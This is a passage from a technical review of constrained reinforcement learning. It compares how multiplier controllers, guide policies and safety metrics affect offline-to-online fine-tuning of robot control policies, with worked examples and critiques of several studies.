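λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

The proportional term K_P Δ responds to the present excess and disappears with it, which damps the oscillation. The integral term K_I I keeps λ above zero when the cost has settled at the limit and the other terms are zero. The derivative term K_D D responds only to a rising cost, even below the limit. With K_P and K_D at zero, the controller is the same as dual ascent.

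Suppose that the limit is 20, that K_P and K_D are 0.01, and that K_I is 0.001. The cost has been at the limit and I is zero. Then the cost jumps to 80, stays there for one more update and drops to 15:

| Cost | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | λ with PID | λ with dual ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.60 | 1.26 | 0.060 |
| 80 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.120 |
| 15 | −0.05 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.115 |

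The PID multiplier is far higher while the cost is too high and lower once the cost has come down.

In simulated navigation tasks, Stooke and colleagues found that proportional control removed most of the oscillation while keeping returns high over a wide range of K_I. A very large K_I also stopped the oscillation, but it made λ swing between extremes and lowered the return. In a difficult task with a four-legged robot, derivative control prevented the cost from overshooting the limit.

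They also observe that λ can drift away from its best value even if it starts there, because each update improves the policy only partially. Fine-tuning would therefore still need a good update rule even with a perfect offline estimate of λ.

The second concerns scale. If the rewards are larger, the multiplier must grow, and the controller's three gains must grow in the same proportion. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the cost part of the policy's gradient to the same size as the reward part. In a navigation task, learning was then nearly identical with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. They call λ = 1 an obvious starting value with this rescaling, though they started from zero. The rescaling could give fine-tuning a reasonable initial multiplier without trial runs, but Marvel does not use it.

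### Marvel's adaptive controller

Retraining the critics makes the policy explore more, so the cost tends to jump in the first updates. Chen and colleagues wanted a controller that responds strongly to this jump and gently near the limit. They therefore let the three gains change during training. The multiplier is

λ = max(0, K_p ẽ + I + K_d D)

Here ẽ is a moving average of the excess cost, which reduces noise in the proportional term. Each update adds K_i times the latest excess to the integral I, which is never allowed to fall below zero, so a long safe period can't build up a negative total that would delay the response to a later violation. D is the rise in the smoothed cost over the last few updates, or zero if the smoothed cost has fallen.

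After each update, the gains change as follows:

K_p ← K_p [1 + 0.05 (c̄ − d) / c̄]

K_i ← K_i [1 + 0.05 (c̄ − d) / c̄]

K_d ← K_d [1 + 0.05 σ / c̄]

where c̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the recent smoothed costs. Each gain stays between 0.1 and 10 times its initial value. With a limit of 20 and an average cost of 80, K_p and K_i grow by 3.75% per update. With an average cost of 15 they shrink by about 1.7%. An unstable cost raises K_d for extra damping. Since σ is never negative, K_d can't decrease, and Chen and colleagues suggest resetting it if the environment changes.

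The formulas have a side effect that Chen and colleagues do not discuss. The relative excess (c̄ − d) / c̄ never exceeds 1, but it has no lower bound as the cost approaches zero. At an average cost of 1 it is −19, so K_p and K_i lose 95% of their value in one update and hit their minimum. If the policy then starts exploring and its cost jumps to 80, the gains need about 60 updates to return to their initial values. The controller is therefore weakest just after a period of extreme caution, like the one the plain warm start went through in BallCircle.

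### Separating the two causes

Chen and colleagues tested several ways of setting the multiplier, with and without retrained critics. They report most of the results as learning curves, so the comparison is mainly qualitative.

| Multiplier | Unchanged offline critics | Retrained critics |
|---|---|---|
| Dual ascent from zero | Poor fine-tuning; stagnation in BallCircle | Large violations and slow learning |
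| Dual ascent from a hand-picked value | Better, but well short of Marvel | Effective cost control |
| PID with fixed gains | Not reported | Average cost near the limit, with frequent large violations |
| Adaptive PID | Much like dual ascent from zero | Best learning speed and stability |

With unchanged critics, neither a good initial multiplier nor a better controller was enough, so bad critics alone can prevent improvement. With retrained critics, the return could rise, and the multiplier determined how often and for how long the cost exceeded the limit. A late or inaccurate multiplier also reduced the return in CarCircle and HalfCheetah. Both the critics and the multiplier caused problems in these experiments, but at different times. In BallCircle, the critics first limit the policy's improvement, and the multiplier matters once the policy reaches the cost limit.

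The hand-picked starting values of λ, 0.65 and 0.5, came from trial runs in the same tasks. A suitable starting value helps, but a real robot would have to commit violations before anyone could find one. Chen and colleagues note that no theory reliably predicts the value, so they adapt λ quickly instead of estimating it in advance.

It is less clear why the adaptive controller worked better than dual ascent. The listed initial gains are 0.0001 for K_p and 0.00001 for K_i and K_d, and the step size for dual ascent is 0.0001. If the cost is 60 over the limit for 15 updates, dual ascent raises λ to 0.09, but the adaptive controller raises it only to about 0.02. The controller's λ stays lower for as long as the excess lasts, because K_i can grow to at most 0.0001, the same as the dual ascent step size, and the proportional term adds at most 0.06.

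With these settings, the controller should have corrected a sustained violation more slowly than dual ascent, yet Chen and colleagues found that it was much faster. Perhaps the experiments used other gains, or the controller updated λ more often than dual ascent did. The result may well hold, but the published settings don't explain it. They also don't explain how λ could have come close to 0.65 within the 15 updates that Marvel needed to find a good policy.

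### Sensitivity to the settings

Chen and colleagues varied the three adaptation coefficients, which are all 0.05 in the formulas above, between 0.01 and 0.5, and the final return and cost stayed similar. The initial gains mattered more. Gains from a public software library, tuned for a different training schedule, made fine-tuning much worse, and letting those gains adapt recovered part of the lost performance.

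Other recent studies found multiplier control more fragile. Spoor and colleagues trained policies from scratch on eight tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. For each cost limit, they compared the best fixed value with dual ascent and a PID controller whose gains were the same in every run. The table shows return and cost for a simple robot that has to reach a goal or push a box.

| Task | Cost limit | Best fixed λ | Dual ascent | PID |
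|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10 | 5.80 / 8.49 | 6.62 / 9.06 | 22.34 / 27.47 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.80 / 25.48 | 22.83 / 25.52 | 24.73 / 30.84 |
| Push | 10 | 0.88 / 11.88 | 0.59 / 8.88 | 1.98 / 10.68 |
| Push | 25 | 4.96 / 28.05 | 4.38 / 25.35 | 5.49 / 20.36 |

In the pushing task, only dual ascent satisfied the limit of 10 and only PID satisfied the limit of 25. In the goal task, PID's cost was nearly three times the stricter limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best and that studies should test several limits. Marvel was tested only with a limit of 20, and its settings worked in most of its ten tasks but not in AntRun.

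The derivative gain can be just as hard to choose. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tested it with a simulated car. When the car had to push a box, a gain of 1 gave an average cost of 35 and a gain of 0.001 gave 121. When it had to press buttons, a gain of 1 gave an average cost of 114, the highest of the three gains tested, and a gain of 0.1 gave 68. *LOCU* (2026) found that, with several constraints at once, only a narrow range of gains kept the cost fairly stable near the limit.

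These learners started from random policies, and Spoor and colleagues trained theirs for 35 million steps per run. None of the three studies tested fine-tuning, where a run of a few hundred thousand steps leaves much less time to recover from a bad choice of gains. But a fine-tuned policy also starts closer to a solution, so λ may not have to move as far.

### Fine-tuning without a multiplier

If mismatched multipliers and pessimistic critics were the only causes of poor transfer, methods that use neither, such as the constrained decision transformer (CDT), should fine-tune well. CDT chooses actions to match a requested reward and cost.

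Fine-tuning improved both return and cost in HalfCheetah. But in BallCircle, it lowered the return and left more than half of the cost allowance unused, which resembles stagnation.

The BallCircle result shows that fine-tuning can become too cautious for other reasons. One possible cause is that the user requests too little reward, which produces a cautious policy much as a multiplier that is too high does. A simple fine-tuning procedure has no rule for raising the request. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned CDT only as a baseline and did not examine the cause.

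*SaFormer* takes only a cost limit, so there is no need to choose a matching pair of targets. It predicts the reward attainable with the remaining cost allowance, then proposes several actions. It discards those whose predicted future cost exceeds the allowance and takes the one with the highest predicted reward from the rest. Because the limit and the predicted costs are in the same units, the method needs no exchange rate between cost and reward.

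During fine-tuning, SaFormer labels each new trajectory with the cost it actually incurred and adds it to the dataset. An extra term in the training objective keeps the actions varied enough to explore. The table shows three of the limits that were lower than the cost of any recorded trajectory.

| Cost limit | Average cost after offline training | Average cost after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 4,045.92 | 3,655.93 |
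| 3,800 | 4,139.33 | 3,722.03 |
| 3,900 | 4,164.42 | 3,837.36 |

The final costs were at most about 2% below these limits, so the model adjusted to each one quite precisely. SAC-Lag would need a new λ for each limit.

However, this test was easier than BallCircle in some respects. The cost was the total torque on the robot's joints, so almost every step had a cost and costs could not be sparse. The 200 new trajectories also more than doubled the dataset, which had about 180 left after the lowest-cost ones were removed. *SaFormer* does not report rewards after fine-tuning, so the lower costs may have come with a large drop in reward.

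### Searching for the multiplier offline

Chemingui and colleagues tried to find a good balance between reward and cost during offline training. Their method, O3SRL, gives an existing offline algorithm, usually TD3+BC, a combined reward for each recorded step:

r′ = r − λ [c − (1 − γ) d]

The term (1 − γ) d spreads the limit over the steps. With γ = 0.99 and d = 5, the allowance is 0.05 per step. At λ = 2.5, a safe step with a reward of 3 counts as 3.125, and an unsafe step with the same reward counts as 0.625.

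Training alternates between two steps:

1. The offline algorithm makes ten updates to the policy using the combined reward for the current λ.
2. O3SRL chooses the next λ at random from a small set, usually five values between 0 and 5, and adjusts their probabilities. A value becomes less likely when the policy scores well under it.

The second step works because the multiplier is meant to minimize the objective. High values of λ become less likely when the policy is under the limit, because they add a large bonus to its score, and more likely when it is over the limit, because they lower the score. With this method of choosing between options, called EXP3, the learner doesn't have to estimate the policy's exact cost offline in every round.

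With a limit of 5, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods to satisfy the constraint in all eight Bullet tasks. In BallCircle, its normalised reward was 0.62 and its constraint value was 0.06 times the limit.

Fixed multipliers did much worse. In DroneCircle with a limit of 20, the five values gave costs of 4.54, 4.33, 2.80, 0.04 and 0 times the limit. The third value was far too low, and the fourth used almost none of the allowed cost. O3SRL, which switched between values during training, reached 0.36 times the limit and earned a slightly higher reward than the fourth value.

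The range allowed for λ also mattered. In Chemingui and colleagues' experiment, the BallCircle cost was 7.2 times the limit when λ was capped at 2, and 0.06 times the limit when it was capped at 5. They argue that capping λ does not change the solution, because if any positive λ solves the problem, λ = 1 does too. That can't be right in general, since changing λ usually changes the best policy.

O3SRL's multiplier would be a more plausible starting point for fine-tuning than BEAR-Lag's 1,500, since it can't exceed 5. One could use the average λ over the last part of offline training, but the final policy was trained with many different multipliers, so it need not be the best policy for their average. The evenly spaced set is also coarse, with nothing between 0 and 1.25, although another set that Chemingui and colleagues tested includes 0.5. TD3+BC also imitates the data, so it may need a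 different multiplier from SAC-Lag.

A more practical obstacle is that O3SRL trains its critics on the combined reward, whereas SAC-Lag needs separate critics for reward and cost. Someone would first have to train these for the final policy, for example by value pre-alignment without pretrained critics to start from, but that version of pre-alignment performed worst in Marvel's ablation. Chemingui and colleagues mention fine-tuning only as future work. A first test could start SAC-Lag from the same policy and critics with λ set to zero, to O3SRL's average and to a hand-picked value, and compare the violations before the cost settles.

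## Keeping the offline policy as a guide

Value pre-alignment and better control of the multiplier both correct what an online learner inherits, but the learner can also inherit less. As in JSRL and PEX, the researcher freezes the offline policy as a guide and trains a separate online policy beside it. The online policy gets its own multiplier, and it can have its own critics, which train on the online objective from the start. It can also be a different kind of network, but it usually starts from random weights, without any of the guide's skill.

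### Choosing without counting the cost so far

While both policies are in use, the agent needs a rule for which of them acts at each step. JSRL goes by the step number, with the guide acting first and the online policy finishing the episode. PEX goes by predicted reward, and Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, included no term for cost. When Yu and colleagues adapted PEX to a cost limit, they scored actions as SAC-Lag does, by Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a). This score takes no account of what the episode has already cost. Suppose that the limit is 30 and λ is 0.5:

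| Proposed action | Future reward | Future cost | Score | Episode cost if 5 already spent | Episode cost if 22 already spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide's | 12 | 10 | 7.0 | 15 | 32 |
| Online policy's | 9 | 7 | 5.5 | 12 | 29 |

The guide's action scores higher in both cases, even though it would probably take the episode over the limit once 22 has been spent.

When the limit applies to the average cost, this is not necessarily a mistake. The agent can't undo the costs so far, and a low-cost episode can make up for a high-cost one. If λ has the right value, a unit of future cost is worth the same amount of reward however much cost the agent has already incurred. But λ is often wrong during learning and changes only between updates, whereas a check on the episode's total cost takes effect immediately.

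### A transformer as the guide

When Chen and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one earlier study of O2O learning under a constraint, and it used a guide. *Guided Online Distillation* (GOLD; Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapted JSRL to tasks with costs. Its guide is a decision transformer, a sequence model that learns to reproduce expert actions from the last 20 steps and the reward still to come. The online policy, a small network with two layers of 256 units, makes 100 decisions in 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.31 seconds for the transformer. This speed matters for a controller that has to react quickly.

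Both policies' steps go into the same replay buffer. Li and colleagues argue that this mixture misleads an ordinary critic, which is supposed to predict the results of the current policy alone. They therefore trained the online policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which evaluates only actions that are in the buffer. IQL fits a state value V(s) to the action values Q(s, a) by minimising

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

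where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an action better than V(s) counts nine times as much as one that is worse by the same amount. V(s) therefore moves towards the value of the best actions in the buffer, whichever policy took them.

GOLD adds the cost to the reward with a fixed weight. It has no multiplier to initialise, but the weight does not change if the policy's cost is above the limit.

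The table compares the reward and cost of GOLD with those of the guide alone and of two learners that started from scratch. The two learners are IQL with the same weighted reward and CVPO, an online method for constrained tasks.

| Task | Guide alone | IQL from scratch | CVPO from scratch | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 450.3 / 40.4 | 630.7 / 17.5 | 502.5 / 7.4 | 688.3 / 3.2 |
| Car-Button | 26.5 / 20.8 | 28.9 / 12.5 | 27.1 / 8.8 | 42.0 / 6.5 |
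| Point-Goal | 24.1 / 15.2 | 31.6 / 10.5 | 32.1 / 8.5 | 33.9 / 8.3 |
| Point-Push | 4.6 / 45.4 | 5.3 / 34.1 | 2.5 / 19.3 | 8.0 / 20.4 |
| Driving | 133.5 / 1.25 | 26.3 / 2.57 | 113.5 / 1.05 | 143.7 / 1.15 |

In all eight robot tasks that Li and colleagues tested, GOLD earned more reward at a lower cost than IQL from scratch, the same learner without a guide. In a driving simulator that replays traffic recorded by Waymo, GOLD reached its destination in 73% of test scenes, compared with 54% for the guide alone, 58% for CVPO and 40% for IQL from scratch.

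The guide's own costs were high, more than twelve times the final policy's in Car-Circle, so a guide does not have to be safe to help train a safer policy. A better guide still helped more. When Li and colleagues replaced the transformer with a smaller network that imitated the same data, the final reward in Car-Button fell from 42.0 to 36.1. They did not fine-tune the transformer, so GOLD's results do not show whether using a guide is better than direct fine-tuning.

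### How RBGA chooses an action

Yu and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026 with residual-budget guide arbitration (RBGA), which also tracks the cost so far. IQL trains the guide offline, and SAC-Lag trains the online policy from random weights.

The guide's role shrinks during training. After i training iterations, it may act only within the first H_i steps of an episode:

H_i = round( H_0 × max(0, 1 − i / N_g) )

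In the main experiments, an episode has at most 75 steps, H_0 is 75 and N_g is 40,000. H_i is therefore 56 after 10,000 iterations and 19 after 30,000. From iteration 40,000 until training ends at 100,000, the online policy acts alone. At the start of each episode, RBGA draws a whole number h at random from 0 to H_i, and the guide can act only in the first h steps. The online policy therefore takes over at many different points during training.

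At each step, RBGA calculates the residual budget, which is the cost limit minus the cost so far:

b_t = d − (c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{t−1})

The general formula discounts the costs, but the experiments used the plain sum. RBGA then estimates two future costs. The estimate q_g is for taking the guide's action now and following the online policy afterwards, and q_o is for taking the online policy's action and continuing in the same way. While the guide is eligible, the choice follows three rules:

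1. If q_g is at most b_t and at most q_o + ζ, the agent takes the guide's action. The margin ζ is the extra cost that RBGA tolerates for following the guide.
2. If the guide's action fails this test and q_o is at most b_t, the agent takes the online policy's action.
3. If both estimates are above b_t, the agent takes the action with the lower estimate.

Suppose that the limit is 30, the episode has cost 22 and the margin is 1. The residual budget is then 8.

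| Guide's estimate | Online policy's estimate | Action taken | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | Online policy's | 10 is over the budget and more than 1 above 7 |
| 6.5 | 6 | Guide's | 6.5 is within the budget and less than 1 above 6 |
| 8.4 | 7.6 | Online policy's | 8.4 is within the margin but over the budget |
| 9 | 12 | Guide's | Both are over the budget and 9 is lower |

The estimates come from a separate pair of networks, not from SAC-Lag's cost critics. SAC-Lag's critics discount future costs with γ = 0.99, and training uses the higher of their two predictions as a precaution. A residual budget needs an undiscounted and unexaggerated figure, so the separate networks use γ = 1, and RBGA averages their predictions. They learn from the steps in the online buffer with the target

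c + q(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action of the current online policy and q is the average prediction, raised to zero if it is negative.

These networks take the state and the action as input, but not the step number. If the state doesn't reveal how much of the episode is left, they give the same estimate with 70 steps remaining as with 5. At an average cost of 0.4 per step, the correct values would be 28 and 2. This error would affect both actions similarly, so it would distort the comparison with the budget more than the comparison between the actions.

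### When the residual budget decides

The residual budget affects fewer choices than one might expect from the three rules. If the guide's estimate is lower than the online policy's, the agent takes the guide's action whatever the budget, under the first rule if the estimate fits the budget and under the third if it does not. If the guide's estimate is higher by more than the margin, the agent always takes the online policy's action.

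The remaining budget therefore affects the choice only when the guide's action has the higher predicted cost and the difference is no more than the margin, as in the second and third rows of the table. If the estimates were 10 for the guide and 7 for the online policy, the online policy would act even if the episode had incurred no cost so far. If they were 6.5 and 6, the guide would act as long as at least 6.5 of the budget was left. Such small differences may be common, because one action out of 75 may change the predicted total very little. But whenever the choice depends on the budget, the two actions differ by at most one unit of predicted cost.

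RBGA does not use predicted reward to choose between actions. At the start of an episode, with the whole budget of 30 available, the agent still rejects a guide action whose estimated cost is 2 units higher, even if it would earn far more reward. RBGA therefore mainly picks the action with the lower estimated cost, with a small preference for the guide.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, had already made stricter use of the cost so far. Their method, SOOPER, lets the new policy act only while

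cost so far + future cost if the guide takes over after this action < d

and otherwise hands control to the guide. (The formula leaves out discounting here too.) SOOPER learns a model of the environment to predict the future cost, and it raises the prediction wherever the model is uncertain. With 22 spent and a limit of 30, the new policy may take an action only if the guide could finish the episode for less than 8.

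SOOPER can therefore still finish the episode within the limit, provided that the guide is safe and the model's uncertainty is realistic. RBGA assumes that the online policy continues, although early in training that policy is less reliable than the guide. Both of RBGA's estimates can exceed the budget even when the guide could finish the episode safely. RBGA's guide also could not serve as SOOPER's fallback without further evidence that it is safe, because IQL trained it on reward alone.

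### Experiments with robot hands

Yu and colleagues tested RBGA on four simulated tasks with two robot hands. In Finger and Joint, the hands pass a ball to a target position. In ArmFinger and ArmJoint, one hand throws an object and the other catches it. The cost penalises moving the index finger outside a permitted range. This limit applies to one joint in Joint and ArmJoint, and to several joints in Finger and ArmFinger.

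The cost limit was 30 in every task, and IQL trained each guide on 1,000,000 recorded steps. Yu and colleagues compared RBGA with six baselines:

- Direct fine-tuning of the offline policy and critics with SAC-Lag
- SAC-Lag from scratch
- SO2 with a cost critic and a multiplier
- PEX with a cost critic and a multiplier
- JSRL with a random switching step in each episode
- JSRL with a switching step that moves earlier in stages

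Both versions of JSRL also had a cost critic and a multiplier.

Yu and colleagues report that RBGA achieved higher reward and succeeded more often than all six baselines while keeping the cost close to the limit. They present the results as learning curves averaged over three random seeds, without a table of final values, so it is hard to tell how large RBGA's lead was or how far its cost exceeded 30 in any task. The ranking was similar when DDPG-Lag, another constrained learner, replaced SAC-Lag, although RBGA's reward in ArmJoint fell temporarily early in training.

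They also tested two tasks with a wheeled robot arm. RBGA outperformed the baselines at picking up and placing an object. When the robot had to close a drawer without entering a restricted area, the cost fell towards the limit during training, so the agent must have exceeded the limit at first.

The comparison with direct fine-tuning tests only part of the transfer problem. Chen and colleagues used CPQ to train a policy under a cost limit, whereas the policy here had learned to maximise reward, and online learning had to add the constraint. Direct fine-tuning and RBGA both learned from the continuous cost, which eases cost sparsity. That shared cost can't explain the gap between them, but either method might do worse with the benchmark's original yes-or-no cost.

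Yu and colleagues ran two ablations to test the parts of RBGA separately. In one, they changed only the schedule for withdrawing the guide. JSRL's schedule, which moves the switching step in stages, often caused large swings in performance or a sharp decline. Drawing the step at random from a shrinking range was more stable, and withdrawing the guide by iteration 40,000 worked well in all four tasks. They attribute the greater stability to a more gradual change in the states the online policy learns from.

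The other ablation switched off the residual-budget mechanism and left the other settings unchanged. The full method met the cost limit earlier than this version, with no loss of reward. The benefit therefore came mainly early in training, while the guide was still in use. It is unclear from the description whether the version without budgets still compared the two cost estimates. If that version let the guide act whenever the guide was eligible, the improvement could come entirely from choosing the action with the lower estimated cost. A run that kept the margin test but treated the budget as unlimited would isolate the effect of counting past costs.

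Yu and colleagues also ran an RBGA policy on a real robot arm and hand, which grasped a cube using position data from a camera system. The test shows that the learned behaviour can work on physical hardware, but all the training took place in simulation. In Wendl and colleagues' experiment, SOOPER started with a policy from a simulator and then learned on a real remote-controlled race car that had to avoid three tyres. Over five runs, it roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

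### The bound on extra cost

Yu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the guide can add to the average cost. Let π be the combination of guide and online policy, and π_o the online policy alone. For either, let the excess be the amount by which its average cost is above the limit, or zero if it is not above. Without discounting, the result is

excess of π ≤ excess of π_o + (ζ + 2ε) × H_i / 2

where ε is the largest error in the cost estimates. The factor H_i / 2 is the average number of steps in which the guide is eligible. In each of them, the guide's action may cost up to ζ more than the online policy's according to the estimates, and errors in the two estimates can hide another 2ε.

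With the experimental settings, H_i starts at 75 and the margin is 1. With perfect estimates, the theorem permits an extra cost of 1 × 37.5 = 37.5, which is more than the limit of 30. If the online policy exactly met the limit, its combination with the guide could have an average cost of 67.5 without contradicting the theorem. An estimation error of 0.5 doubles the extra to 75. The extra shrinks as RBGA withdraws the guide, to 9.5 after 30,000 iterations and to zero after 40,000.

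The actual excess may be much smaller, because this bound ignores the budget test in the first rule. If the environment were deterministic and the estimates were perfect, that test would keep every episode within the limit whenever the online policy alone would. This guarantee no longer holds when outcomes are random. Suppose the online policy costs 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half, depending on chance in the first step. Its average is 25, which satisfies the limit. In the zero-cost episodes, guide actions could add 20 in steps of 1 without failing the budget test, which would raise the average to 35.

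The first term on the right matters even more at the start of training, because the theorem compares the combination with the online policy, which at that point has random weights and may far exceed the limit. The theorem doesn't rule out violations caused by the online policy, however safe the guide is.

The theorem also assumes that the online policy stays the same during an episode. In the experiments, training resumed after every eight steps, so a 75-step episode included about nine rounds of ten updates. Yu and colleagues give a second version of the theorem that allows updates during an episode. It adds a term for every increase in the online policy's future cost that an update causes. They note that accurate cost estimates alone do not keep this term small.

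### The price of starting from random weights

RBGA keeps only the guide policy from the offline stage. The online policy and its critics have new weights, and the replay buffer contains only online steps. The million recorded steps therefore influence learning only through the guide's actions, which stop after 40,000 iterations. PEX also keeps the offline critic and the dataset.

The missing knowledge has to come from interaction. RBGA collected 4,096 steps from 512 parallel copies of the environment every ten training iterations, or about 41 million steps over 100,000 iterations. That is 41 times the size of the offline dataset and more than 130 times the highest estimate for a BallCircle run in the study by Chen and colleagues. A simulator can supply that much experience, but a real hand would have to attempt the task over half a million times to collect it.

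The cost comparison isn't available at first either. The agent takes 500,000 steps to fill the buffer before training starts. For the next 2,000 iterations, while the cost networks learn, the guide acts whenever it is eligible. Altogether, the agent takes about 1.3 million steps before RBGA compares any costs. During these steps, an untrained or barely trained policy controls roughly half of a full-length episode on average.

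Guided learning has so far done badly in short runs. After 500 updates in BallCircle, Chen and colleagues' version of JSRL had a return of 1.6 and a cost of 165.4, and their version of PEX had a return of −4.3 and a cost of 39.9. Both did far worse than the offline policy that guided them. Chen and colleagues take such results as a reason to fine-tune the offline policy instead of using it only as a guide.

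The difference in training length explains part of the disagreement with Yu and colleagues, whose learners made 200 times as many updates. It can't explain all of it, because SAC-Lag from scratch reached a return of 241.7 and a cost of 10.9 in the same 500 updates. The mixed replay buffer that worried Li and colleagues may have contributed, since Chen and colleagues also used an ordinary critic. However, RBGA learned well with SAC-Lag and a mixed buffer, so a mixed buffer does not prevent learning when data are plentiful.

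The online policy could start as a copy of the guide instead of from random weights, while the original stays frozen. Its first actions would be no more dangerous than the guide's, and the cost estimates would describe a competent policy from early on. New critics could quickly spoil the copy, as they can in a warm start, but the frozen guide could still act. Yu and colleagues did not test this combination. Direct fine-tuning keeps the offline weights but has no guide, while RBGA and JSRL have a guide but do not copy its weights into the online policy. Testing the combination on the same four tasks would measure how much of the 41 million steps goes into relearning what the guide could already do.

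## Safety of the final policy and safety while learning

A fine-tuning method can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another. In the drawer task, for example, RBGA brought the cost down towards the limit, but only after the robot had exceeded it. Researchers use the word "safe" for at least four properties of fine-tuning:

- The final policy's expected cost is within the limit.
- The total cost of all training episodes is low.
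- No forbidden event, such as a collision, occurs at any step.
- The agent's actions stay close to those in the dataset.

If cost counts only forbidden events, a run without them has zero cost throughout. Apart from that, none of these properties implies another.

### Adding up the cost of training

Suppose that the limit is 20 and that three learners train for 500 episodes each:

| Learner | Cost per episode | Final cost | Total cost | Total excess over the limit |
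|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 for 25 episodes, then 15 | 15 | 10,125 | 2,500 |
| B | 19 throughout | 19 | 9,500 | 0 |
| C | 25 throughout | 25 | 12,500 | 2,500 |

A and C exceed the limit by the same total amount, but only A ends with a policy that satisfies it. B never exceeds the limit, yet its total cost is almost as high as A's, because the total includes cost that the limit allows.

Marvel resembles learner A because its cost can jump in the first updates and still end within the limit. To take training into account, Chen and colleagues also plotted the highest return reached so far against the cumulative cost since training began. Marvel had the highest return for a given cumulative cost. But this measure doesn't reflect whether the policy that earned the return was within the limit. In BallRun, for example, the plot fully counts the return of 1,055.9 that SAC-Lag from scratch had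 after 100 updates, which was more than three times Marvel's final return but came at a cost of 75.4.

The FOSP study by Cao and colleagues uses "cost regret", which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. Despite its name, it makes no comparison with a limit. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, use a stricter measure that corresponds to the last column of the table:

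Σ max(0, C(π_k) − d)

Here π_k is the policy in episode k. In this sum, unlike in an average, a cautious episode can't offset an unsafe one.

Even a sum of zero permits forbidden events, because the limit allows some cost. If each collision costs 1, a limit of 20 allows 20 collisions per episode. A limit of 0 would rule them out in theory, but it breaks dual ascent because the cost can never be below the limit, so the multiplier can rise but never fall.

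### Exploring near the data

Some researchers treat closeness to the data as a source of safety. Swaminathan and Hazra (2026), in *SPAARS*, train a conditional variational autoencoder on the recorded actions. CPQ uses such a network to detect unfamiliar actions, whereas SPAARS uses it to produce familiar ones. A "latent" policy chooses a short code, and the decoder turns the code into an action that resembles the recorded ones. In its basic version, online training has three phases:

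1. Only the latent policy acts. It earns a bonus for exploring unfamiliar territory. Meanwhile, a second policy, which outputs actions directly, learns to imitate it.
2. Once the bonus has levelled off and the imitation is accurate enough, SPAARS blends the two actions. The second policy's share grows from 0 to 1.
3. The second policy acts alone and can choose any action.

SPAARS gives up the restriction because the decoder can't reproduce every action exactly. Swaminathan and Hazra prove that this costs at most

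L ε / (1 − γ)

in return, provided that the dataset covers the actions of the best policy. Here ε is the decoder's average error and L is the most that the value can change per unit of change in the action. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1, the bound is 10 L, so even a small error might matter.

The blending phase is also risky because if one policy steers left of an obstacle and the other steers right, the average of their actions may lead straight into it. Imitation in the first phase makes such disagreements less likely but doesn't rule them out.

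Swaminathan and Hazra say that their safety guarantee is strongest when the demonstrations are safe, but their formal condition requires only that the demonstrator's expected return stay above some minimum. A driver who earns a high return by speeding could meet this condition. The exploration bonus can also lead the agent into new states, where an action that was safe in a recorded state may be dangerous.

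On the simulated Hopper robot, SPAARS's return started at about 55, dipped while control passed to the second policy, and reached 92.7 after 300,000 steps. On Walker2d, it rose from about 63 to 102.9. The comparison policies, trained only offline with IQL, scored 66.3 on Hopper and 78.3 on Walker2d. These results show that exploration can start near the data and still lead to high returns, but the experiments did not measure cost or violations, so they provide no evidence that this approach prevents harm.

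Staying near the data can also preserve harmful behaviour, as it did for the policy that Chen and colleagues trained to imitate a mixed dataset. Removing the dangerous examples does not by itself solve this. When Cao and colleagues varied FOSP's data mix, mostly safe data led to an aggressive policy that often broke the constraint, and mostly unsafe data led to an overly cautious one. They attribute this to their learned model of the environment, which predicts costs poorly when the data are unbalanced.

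### FOSP and the probability of a violation

FOSP aims for the strictest property, a policy that never violates the constraint. Its design has four parts:

1. **World model.** Networks compress each camera image into a compact state and predict the next state, the reward and the cost. FOSP uses them to generate short imagined sequences, so the policy can train without moving the robot.
2. **Critic training.** FOSP trains its reward and cost critics with the asymmetric loss from IQL to limit errors about unfamiliar actions. Because the world model is inaccurate at first, recorded outcomes also enter the loss. Cao and colleagues call this "in-sample" training, although the imagined sequences include actions that the policy proposes.
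3. **Reachability estimate.** Another network estimates the probability that the policy will violate the constraint at any later step. This estimate decides whether the policy should pursue reward or reduce cost.
4. **Safe policy expansion.** During fine-tuning, a version of PEX that also considers predicted cost chooses between the frozen offline policy and a new one.

The reachability network learns p(s), the probability of a later violation, from the target

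max{ v(s), γ_u p(s′) }

where v(s) is 1 if the present state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and γ_u is slightly below 1. The probability of staying safe is u = 1 − p. In offline training, the policy imitates each recorded action with the weight

w = u exp(β₁ A_r) + (1 − u) exp(−β₂ A_c)

A_r is how much the action's expected reward exceeds what is typical for the state, and A_c is the same comparison for cost. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how strongly these differences affect the action's weight. For example, suppose both constants are 1 and an action has one unit more expected reward and one unit more expected cost than usual. Its weight is about 2.5 in a state with u = 0.9 and 0.6 in a state with u = 0.1, compared with 1 for a typical action. The policy therefore learns to take this action where it is probably safe and avoid it where a violation is likely. An additional penalty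 discourages predicted cost.

For policy expansion, FOSP scores each proposed action by

Q_r(s, a) / R_max − Q_c(s, a) / C_max

where R_max and C_max are the highest possible discounted totals of reward and cost. This puts both on a similar scale without a multiplier, but it also fixes the exchange rate between them. As in PEX, the choice is random, with higher scores more likely, so the riskier action always keeps some chance.

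The table shows FOSP's reward and cost on five simulated tasks in which a robot navigates by camera. The robot is either a simple "point" robot or a car, and the number in each task's name gives its level of difficulty.

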